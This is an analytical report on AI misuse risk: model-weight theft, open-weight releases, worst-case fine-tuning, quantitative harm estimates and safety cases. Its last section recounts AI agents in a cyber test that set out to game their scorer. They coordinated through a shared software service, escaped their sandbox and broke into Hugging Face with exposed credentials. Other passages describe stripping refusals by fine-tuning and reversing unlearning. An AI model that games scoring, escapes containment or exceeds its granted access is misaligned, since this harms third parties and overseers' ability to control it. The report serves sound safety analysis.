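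The copier's purpose is usually different too. A company that distils Claude to sell a better chatbot doesn't intend a catastrophe, so it isn't the kind of threat actor that Google's definition of misuse requires. The misuse begins when somebody uses the resulting model to cause harm, which may be easier if the company has added weak safeguards or none.

### When a model's discoveries are worth stealing

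On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems now in use. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US agencies said the advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies did not name the affected systems, and they expect such abilities to spread, including to criminals and hostile states.

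In July, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in a proposed encryption method designed to resist quantum computers and in a simplified version of AES, a widely used encryption standard (CyberScoop, *Here's what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms*). Days before the NSA's warning, the company said that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical method of attacking mathematical problems that encryption relies on, but that nobody could yet use it in practice. Gupta's claim that the companies had developed software capable of breaking some encryption standards goes further than the agencies' public statements.

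A discovery like this is much easier to steal than a model. It might fit in a ten-page document, so limits on outgoing data would hardly slow a thief down, and an employee could memorise the main idea. Understanding it wouldn't take thousands of processors, although using it might take a lot of computing. A company that guarded its weights perfectly but kept its research notes on an ordinary office network could still lose the most dangerous thing its model had produced.

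The loss would also affect information encrypted in the past. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. If a government sent a list of its informants in 2024 and an adversary recorded the message, upgrading the encryption in 2027 would not protect that list. UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Taiwanese account of the Financial Times article, also cites the NSA as saying that an adversary who stole the discoveries could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data.

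Upgrading protects future messages, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other companies have publicly supported doing it faster. The American and British goal for upgrading is the start of 2031, so a stolen method could remain useful against some organisations for about four years. A thief who took the weights of the model behind the discovery might be able to repeat the work and look for other weaknesses that nobody had reported.

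### What stronger security costs

Rosen says that defending against a capable state would require companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and let fewer employees access the models. According to UDN, she expects this to slow down improvements to the models and have a real economic cost. If the restrictions slowed a laboratory's research by 10 per cent, it would fall about five weeks behind an otherwise equally fast competitor in a year, which is a serious disadvantage when companies release new models every few months.

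The cost argument applies much less to the basic measures. Reducing the number of copies of the weights or requiring a second person's approval may irritate researchers, but RAND estimates that companies could adopt its priorities within a year, which suggests that the delay would be modest. It would be hard to justify omitting these measures on competitive grounds.

Isolation is harder to combine with a commercial service. A model with millions of customers has to answer requests over the internet from many data centres, whereas a model used only by the developer's staff could run on a separate network. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because releasing them would help competitors. Google recommends the strongest security for these models, and if companies withhold them anyway, isolating them might not sacrifice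 much revenue.

But a model that automates research needs extensive access to the company's code, training systems and computing power. Without that access, it would lose much of its value, and isolating the whole research operation would slow down everyone who works there. Google recommends level 4 for such models even though it expects this to hinder innovation substantially.

Tighter access could also make outside scrutiny harder. In the same week as the Financial Times report, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah. Each evaluator with such access is another person a foreign intelligence service could bribe or deceive. Developers can reduce this risk by letting evaluators run tests on site but not copy the weights, but this requires staff and slows the evaluators down.

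A developer pays the full cost of better security, but much of the benefit goes to people who will never use its models. If a state stole a model and used it to attack another country's hospitals, the developer might keep most of its customers. This supports Neuberger's view that companies should have to meet a security standard, since one that spent heavily alone could fall behind competitors that didn't. Rosen also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and security expertise, because a company can't easily plan against a foreign intelligence service if only the government knows what that service can do.

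## What changes when capable weights are published?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can legally get what a thief would otherwise have to steal. The developer also can't take the model back. It can offer a safer version, but attackers won't switch to it.

People differ in how much they can do with a published model, because the largest ones need expensive servers and retraining them takes skill. These barriers protect less than they seem to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one skilled team can strip out the safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download.

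Google's definition of misuse covers "deployed or exfiltrated" models, and neither word fits a published model well. Nobody took the weights without permission, so the model isn't exfiltrated. It is deployed in the sense that its developer put it into use, but most of the deployment safeguards Google lists, such as account moderation and user verification, work only if the developer still runs the service people use to access the model.

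Google covers publication mainly in its security rules. It may accept less protection against theft than it recommends if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. This makes practical sense, because there is little point in guarding a file that anyone can download. But Google is then treating the decision to publish as an exception to a rule about theft, and it doesn't explain how it would weigh the benefits against the risks.

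### How long closed models stay ahead

The best open-weight models are usually several months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the average lag at four months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for cyber.

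| What the researchers measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Attacks on a simulated network (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber ability (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's four-month estimate of the lag depends on a generous test. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. They think their method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and developers of closed models don't always release their best ones.

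AISI's two results differ because one comes from short tasks that each test a particular skill and the other from a long simulated attack. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the 70 short tasks. On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI considers the attack comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

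The lag between closed models and equally capable open-weight ones limits what a closed developer's protections can achieve. Suppose a company releases a model in January with safeguards that nobody can bypass and security that nobody can breach, and another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model in July. The first company has delayed misuse by six months, because attackers can then download the second model. If someone had stolen the first model in January, they would have had a lead of about six months over people who waited.

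Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models has made the debate about restricting the strongest closed ones irrelevant. That goes too far, because the average lag of open models doesn't predict how quickly they will match an unusually large advance. AISI says its results don't show whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

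Later evidence suggests that those jumps were hard to match. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and planned to publish its weights that month. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest closed models. In August, Epoch AI wrote that no open model yet had the cyber abilities that OpenAI and Anthropic were restricting. If GLM-5.3's lag is measured from its announcement in August, the model matched closed models from about February, before Mythos Preview.

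Whether a delay of four to seven months is useful depends on who has to prepare. A browser company could use a restricted model to find and repair hundreds of flaws in that time, but a water company that needs two years to replace its control equipment could not finish. The lag may be different for biological weapons, since AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities.

### Does one more release add anything?

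Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. If an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already public, a terrorist gains little from another model. Google allows this argument when judging both its deployment safeguards and its security.

Publishing a model often adds little risk when an equally capable one is already on the internet. Withholding an exact equivalent would stop nobody, and the developer would lose the benefits of publishing. But it is hard to establish that two models are equally capable. AISI compared the cost of tasks that both Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro solved every time. At advertised prices, Opus cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, about 45 times less. A criminal who wants to attack thousands of targets might care more about that difference than about a small gap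 in test scores. Zhang adds that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to set.

The more serious objection is that each developer can justify a release by pointing to models that others have already published. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe attack is 1 per cent, and each company publishes only if its model raises the current chance by no more than a tenth. The first release raises it to 1.1 per cent, which becomes the baseline for the second. After ten such releases the chance is about 2.6 per cent, and after twenty it is about 6.7 per cent. Every company has followed the rule, even though it would have barred the first from causing the whole increase by itself.

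Publication makes this worse because published weights remain available permanently, so the baseline can't come back down. A rival with a badly protected service, by contrast, may repair its safeguards next month, and other developers can then no longer use it as an excuse.

Google's capability thresholds avoid the problem of a moving baseline because they compare a model with a world without generative AI. But the problem recurs when Google decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable.

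A fixed limit on total risk would prevent the gradual rise, but one company can't impose it on the others. If nine developers refuse to publish a dangerous model and the tenth publishes it, attackers have it anyway. That is a reason for common rules, but they may not cover open-weight models, which matter most here. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models apparently leaves out open ones.

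### Testing for the worst case

Testing a model as its developer publishes it can be misleading, because attackers can change it. A model that refuses every question about pathogens will score zero on a test of dangerous biology even if it knows the answers. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore trained a version of the model to be as harmful as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

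The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. First, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut refusals almost to zero while preserving its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory instructions with mistakes that another model had inserted for it to find. For cyber attacks, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

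After the biological training, the model beat OpenAI's rough estimate of expert performance on long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The published model had scored zero on these questions because it refused to answer. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. In tests by SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3, OpenAI's closed model, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's open R1 with web access.

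The cyber training had little effect. The retrained model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the change was within the margin of error. It could not complete any of five simulated attacks without hints. Many of its failures came from general weaknesses that more hacking practice did not fix, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk but did not significantly advance what was possible. The true difference between gpt-oss and rival open models may be smaller than they measured, because they didn't retrain the rivals, and doing so would probably have raised those models' scores.

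The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, so a model no better than o3 should be below it too. But gpt-oss could be riskier than o3 even with the same scores, because anyone could retrain it, while customers used o3 behind safeguards that OpenAI could repair.

The result is also specific to 2025, but the weights will remain public. Wallace and colleagues used fairly little training data and simple tools, and someone in 2028 might get more out of the same weights. They also warned that a series of releases could each look harmless but together reach a dangerous level. They thought even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

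In November 2026, Tse and colleagues argued that developers need to run this kind of test, worst-case retraining, before an open release. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models. They also argued that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because more people can alter it and nobody can monitor them.

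Their framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a model in the green zone if the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has maliciously retrained it. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, it suspends the release. The framework has no formula for choosing the zone, so the developer must weigh the model's abilities, the people who might exploit it, the settings in which it will run and how well society could withstand the harm. Two companies could easily reach different judgements, especially when one of them has a commercial reason to publish.

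Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, then access widened, and the company published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave some defenders time to prepare, but the final model could still do harm. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public before users received the updates, so an attacker could study a fix to find the flaw and exploit it in the meantime.

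### Protection that stays in the weights

If nobody can monitor a published model, any lasting protection has to be built into the model itself. Refusal training doesn't last, because a small amount of retraining removes it. Some developers have tried "unlearning", which trains a finished model to forget dangerous material. According to Tse and colleagues, this tends to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it, and researchers have reversed leading methods with as few as ten unrelated training examples.

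A more promising approach is to keep the dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. A program searched every document for terms linked to biological threats. In one version, it removed every document with at least two such terms, over 8 per cent of the total. In another, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

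The filtered models did much worse on the dangerous subjects and no worse on unrelated ones. The filtering also resisted being undone when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens, or fragments of text, about biological threats. Earlier protections had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

That is a big improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion used to train each model. The attacker OpenAI imagined, with millions of dollars to spend, could continue much longer. The unfiltered model also answered only half of a set of four-option biology questions correctly, so the experiment doesn't show whether filtering would work on a model that knows as much as an expert.

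Filtering also can't stop a model from using information an attacker supplies. If someone gives a filtered model the relevant papers, perhaps through a search tool, it can read and apply them. O'Brien and colleagues found that another technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, helped against this. But when they retrained a model and also gave it the documents, every defence they tested failed.

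OpenAI got a less encouraging result when it roughly halved several sets of biology data used to train gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on the full sets. The two results are compatible because halving the data still leaves plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject almost completely.

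Removing dangerous knowledge completely would make a model less useful for medicine if medicine relies on the same knowledge. Filtering training data would probably work even less well against cyber attacks, because a model that can repair software has to understand how software fails. Developers could instead put a dangerous skill in a separate part of the model and leave that part out when they publish, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

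### What people gain from open weights

A hospital can run a published model on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company. A university can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. Neither has to worry that the supplier will change or withdraw the model. Safety researchers also benefit, because some methods of studying how a model works require access to its weights. AISI says its Model Transparency team does some of this work.

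Open models can help defenders too. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. The platform's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Closed models' filters sometimes block legitimate security work, so defenders may need a model that won't refuse their requests during an emergency.

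The same lack of refusals also helps attackers. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block attack work in the joint British and American tests, according to The Decoder. A critic quoted by The Next Web calls Delangue's claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital can't. Zhang similarly argues that an attacker needs only one successful route, while a defender has to guard them all. Hugging Face's success during one attack doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more, particularly since the company has far more AI expertise than most victims.

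Publishing weights may also reduce one kind of misuse, the use of AI by a few leaders to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that this could happen if no one else had access to the most capable systems. Published weights would give rivals, courts and journalists a model of their own, though they would need enough computing power to use it. This benefit is hard to get any other way, because a company can withdraw any access it grants.

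Many of the other benefits don't require the newest model or unrestricted downloads. A year-old model may be good enough for a hospital to summarise patient notes, and a developer can let approved researchers study the weights without publishing them. Tse and colleagues favour such intermediate arrangements for models in their yellow zone. These arrangements disadvantage people whom the developer doesn't know or trust, such as a student in a poor country, who would have had the same access as everyone else under a full release.

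## How is the size of the risk estimated?

Analysts usually estimate misuse risk by multiplying the number of attacks attempted in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm a successful attack causes.

Expected harm a year = attempts × chance of success × harm of a success

To find a model's contribution, they calculate this with and without the model, then subtract. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 50 groups a year try to make and release a dangerous pathogen, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success without AI. That gives 0.05 expected successes a year, or one every 20 years.

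| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected successes a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 50 | 0.1% | 0.05 | None |
| Model without safeguards | 50 | 0.3% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Safeguards deny help to 90% of attempts | 50 | 0.1% for 45 attempts, 0.3% for 5 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Weights leak and attempts double | 100 | 0.3% | 0.30 | 0.25 |

If each success killed 10,000 people, the model would add 1,000 expected deaths a year without safeguards, 100 with them and 2,500 after the leak.

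Doubling any one of the three inputs doubles the total, so the input that matters most is the one that could change most. In this example, safeguards matter more than the number of attempts, because losing the safeguards alone would raise the expected successes from 0.06 to 0.15 a year, while doubling the attempts alone would raise them to 0.12. In a real estimate, the harm from a successful attempt may matter even more. An analyst might misjudge the number of attempts by a factor of ten, but an outbreak could kill a hundred people or ten million.

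### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Nobody has a reliable count of attempts to start an epidemic, so researchers ask experts to estimate the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

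The median expert put the annual probability of the epidemic, which would kill at least 100,000 people, at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Expected deaths would then rise from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500.

The experts also considered a world in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They put the risk in that world at 1.25 per cent, but at 0.4 per cent if frontier models had closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and if the law required companies that sell DNA to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove about 90 per cent of the increase in risk. A developer can't attribute that whole reduction to its own safeguards, because the figure includes the effect of DNA screening.

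Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk was already 1.5 per cent. Yet Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that when the institute later surveyed 77 other experts and superforecasters, the median was still 0.3 per cent. The two surveys used different groups and slightly different questions, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that a high test score changes experts' estimates less than they expect.

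A more detailed estimate comes from Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which covers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus. Righetti, who works at the research organisation GovAI, divides the formula into six inputs:

- the number of people with a given level of education
- the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory
- the share whom the authorities would catch or stop
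- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti then imagines an AI system that enables another 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. Among science graduates, the share who could make the virus rises from 1 to 11 per cent, and the share who would try doubles from 0.03 to 0.06 in a million. Across all the groups, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

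Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These estimates only weakly confirm the analysis, because the reviewers had seen Righetti's reasoning. The scenario was also hypothetical, and the laboratory trial with novices found no sign that mid-2025 models gave such a large gain.

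### Models of cyber attacks

Cyber attacks are common enough to provide some data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Many of the researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risk. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, and broke each attack into steps that must all succeed.

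They set a baseline mostly with figures from before attackers widely used AI. They then showed nine security experts a series of increasingly difficult hacking tasks and asked how each input would change if a model could complete them. The experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. This took so much work that the human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five fictional experts.

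In the models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. In some of those seven, AI mainly increased the number of attackers, while in others it made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

The simulated experts are a weak point. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also oddly estimated that AI reduced expected losses from espionage by the most capable states. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrow ranges these experts gave, which lowered the average. The result is also hard to reconcile with the GTG-1002 campaign, in which a suspected state group had Claude carry out much of its spying. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

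*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) used a similar method to compare developers' thresholds. It started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and calculated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion, or about 14 per cent.

They then multiplied this amount by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. This number is 1 for a public service, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for open weights. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, restrictions would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access. Safeguards that cut exposure by 90 per cent would still leave $6.8 billion a year in added harm.

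Anterola and colleagues call these figures illustrative. They chose the multipliers and many other inputs themselves, and they didn't subtract for the help AI gives defenders. About $50 billion of the increase comes from common crimes such as phishing, so the total is little help in estimating the chance of a single catastrophe. They tried the same approach for biological weapons but decided there was too little evidence to set a numerical limit.

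### A safety case for safeguards

A developer can also use the formula in a safety case to argue that its safeguards are good enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of a deployment is acceptable. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds for misuse, in which the developer argues either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that protections will keep attackers from using it.

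*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument that an imaginary developer could make based on its protections. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer pays a team of testers to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how long this takes. Other testers measure how much time an attacker would lose to account bans.

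The developer combines these times with experts' estimates of how long attackers would persist:

Expected harm a year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage done by a successful attempt. The function f(t) describes how attackers vary in the time they are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers. The developer does this calculation with and without the model and subtracts the second result from the first.

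In this model, safeguards work by making attackers spend more time. As an invented example, suppose an attacker using an unprotected AI model has a 10 per cent chance of success after 60 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 90 days, the attacker needs 150 days to reach the same chance. If half of attackers would persist for 60 days but only one in twenty would persist for 150, the safeguards prevent most of the harm, even though anyone patient enough could defeat them.

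The developer keeps testing after release, and the testers may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them, as real attackers would. If the estimated risk is about to pass the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards suddenly appeared. The risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers still had work to do, so a month was enough time to respond.

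That result depends on attacks being slow. A month would be far too long if a criminal could use the jailbreak to shut down a hospital network in a weekend. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that happen quickly or require only a few requests.

The number of attempts is also fixed in the model, whereas Righetti expects more people to try when an attack becomes easier. If news of a jailbreak attracted new attackers, attempts would rise just as protection failed. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think such a model is generally more helpful than none.

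### How Google judges the remaining risk

Google requires a safety case before the full external release of a model that has reached one of its critical misuse thresholds, but it doesn't promise to calculate expected harm. It lists five factors it could consider when assessing the remaining risk, and each is relevant to some part of the formula.

| What Google may consider | What it helps to estimate |
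|---|---|
| How well the safeguards work | The share of attempts that get the model's help |
| How likely and how serious misuse would be, including after later improvements to the model or a failure of the safeguards | The number of attempts, their chance of success and the harm |
| How widely Google will release the model | How many attackers can reach it |
| What other public models can do and how well their developers protect them | How well attackers would do without this model |
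| How often people have misused similar models, and with what results | The number of attempts and the harm |

Google does not publish the weight it gives each factor or a numerical limit for acceptable risk. It says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Two reviewers could therefore agree on every factor and still disagree about whether to release the model. A numerical limit would make such a disagreement easier to see, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that such limits are hard to apply reliably because future risks are complex and uncertain.

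### Why the estimates are so uncertain

Severe attacks are rare and often hidden. Attackers seldom publish their failures, and companies may conceal a break-in to protect their reputation, as Murray and colleagues point out. To estimate the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker, Righetti had to use evidence from other fields. Even 50 years without such an attack would be consistent with a yearly chance of up to about 6 per cent, so the historical record can't show whether the true figure is 0.15 or 1.0 per cent.

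More data doesn't solve the problem for cyber attacks. The $500 billion estimate that Anterola and colleagues use has a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a real increase of $68 billion could go unnoticed in the totals.

It is also hard to convert a model's test score into an attacker's chance of success. Murray and colleagues say that no objective data connects the two, so they rely on experts' judgement. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes predicting a new model's uplift from its test scores, using the results of past trials with people. Developers would then run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift was worryingly high. This would be much faster than running a trial for every model, but the predictions would be poor if few relevant trials existed.

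*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift measured in written tests with uplift measured in laboratories. It also recommends separate estimates for different kinds of user. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent and a state's from 50 to 55 per cent, the novice would get the larger relative uplift, but the model would add far more expected harm to each attempt by the state.

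*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical paper, objected more broadly that existing studies were "nascent, often speculative in nature, or limited" in method and transparency. A randomised laboratory trial has since weakened that objection. The objection still applies to estimates of yearly deaths, because one trial provides only part of one input to them.

Good data on typical attacks may not be enough to estimate the average harm, because rare disasters can account for most of it. Suppose 99 of every 100 successful attacks kill ten people each and the other kills a million. The average is about 10,000 deaths per successful attack, almost all from the one disaster. If the disaster happened once in 1,000 successful attacks instead, the average would be about 1,000. A handful of past attacks would be too few to show which rate is correct.

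Righetti's figures have the same problem. The 14,000 expected deaths are a middle estimate, with a 90 per cent range from 1,200 to 305,000. Because the range extends much further above 14,000 than below it, the average over all the possibilities is probably several times higher. By Righetti's own reckoning, a company that planned around the middle figure would underestimate the risk.

Expected harm also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. Small frauds that together cost $70 billion every year have the same expected cost as a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $7 trillion disaster, but a government would prepare for them very differently. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount.

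### The case for explicit guesses

Defenders of these methods accept that many of the inputs are guesses, but argue that a developer has to guess anyway when it decides whether to release a model, and that other people can check and correct a guess only if it is explicit. Murray and colleagues say that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, and point out that nuclear power and aviation also took decades to develop rigorous methods. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because those industries improved by learning from failures, which nobody wants to do with biological weapons.

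The laboratory trial with novices made it possible to check some forecasts without waiting for a disaster. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected 12 per cent of participants to succeed with only the internet and 27 per cent to succeed with AI models as well. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 30 and 40 per cent.

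Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Their estimates also moved closer together, though this may be partly because they had seen one another's answers.

The forecasters also said how future evidence would change their estimates. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 per cent. Saying this in advance makes it harder for them to explain away an unwelcome result. But the trial could test only their predictions about laboratory work, not their estimates of the outbreak risk, and nobody yet knows whether 0.2 or 0.3 per cent is closer to the truth.

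Comparisons between safeguards are more reliable than estimates of total harm, because some of the unknown inputs cancel out. In the invented example at the start, safeguards that deny help to 90 per cent of attempts remove 90 per cent of the model's contribution, whether there are five attempts a year or 500. A developer could identify the better of two safeguards without knowing how many people want to attack, but to show that the remaining risk was below a fixed number of deaths, it would have to estimate the number of attempts and the harm a successful attempt would cause.

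## Which cases cross the line between misuse and loss of control?

Three questions help to classify a case: whose goal did the harm serve, who could have stopped it, and which protection failed? In simple cases, all three answers suggest the same category. If a fraudster jailbreaks a chatbot to write malware, for example, the case looks like misuse because the harm serves the fraudster's goal, the developer could have banned the account, and the developer's refusal training and classifiers failed. Other cases are harder because one answer suggests misuse and another suggests loss of control.

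### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must attack software through a known flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. It ran the agents in sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments that should have kept them off the internet.

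Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software, and then used flaws in that service to reach the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code repositories.

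At OpenAI's offices, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

No human wanted the attack. The hundreds of agents involved were trying to get a passing score. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, but believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer apparently didn't check how the agents had obtained the flags.

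The later investigation found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this is misalignment, because the agents knowingly caused harm that their developer did not intend. The finding contradicts Fortune's report in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee may still be right, since an agent can knowingly break a rule without aiming to do damage.

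It is less clear that this was loss of control. In CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research calls it a warning shot for loss-of-control failures that more capable models could cause. But OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what they were doing. The agents reached the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI connected them with the attack on 20 July, when it began shutting down the test and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. OpenAI could have stopped them during those twelve days but didn't know it needed to, so "temporary loss of control" seems a fair description.

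OpenAI had earlier chances to act. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the agents, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over the software service. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

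Several protections failed. Training had sometimes rewarded the models for cheating and for probing the systems around them, the sandbox had a way out, and staff didn't act firmly enough on the alerts. OpenAI had turned off the filters against misuse, which it says would have flagged the agents' work. It also found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products.

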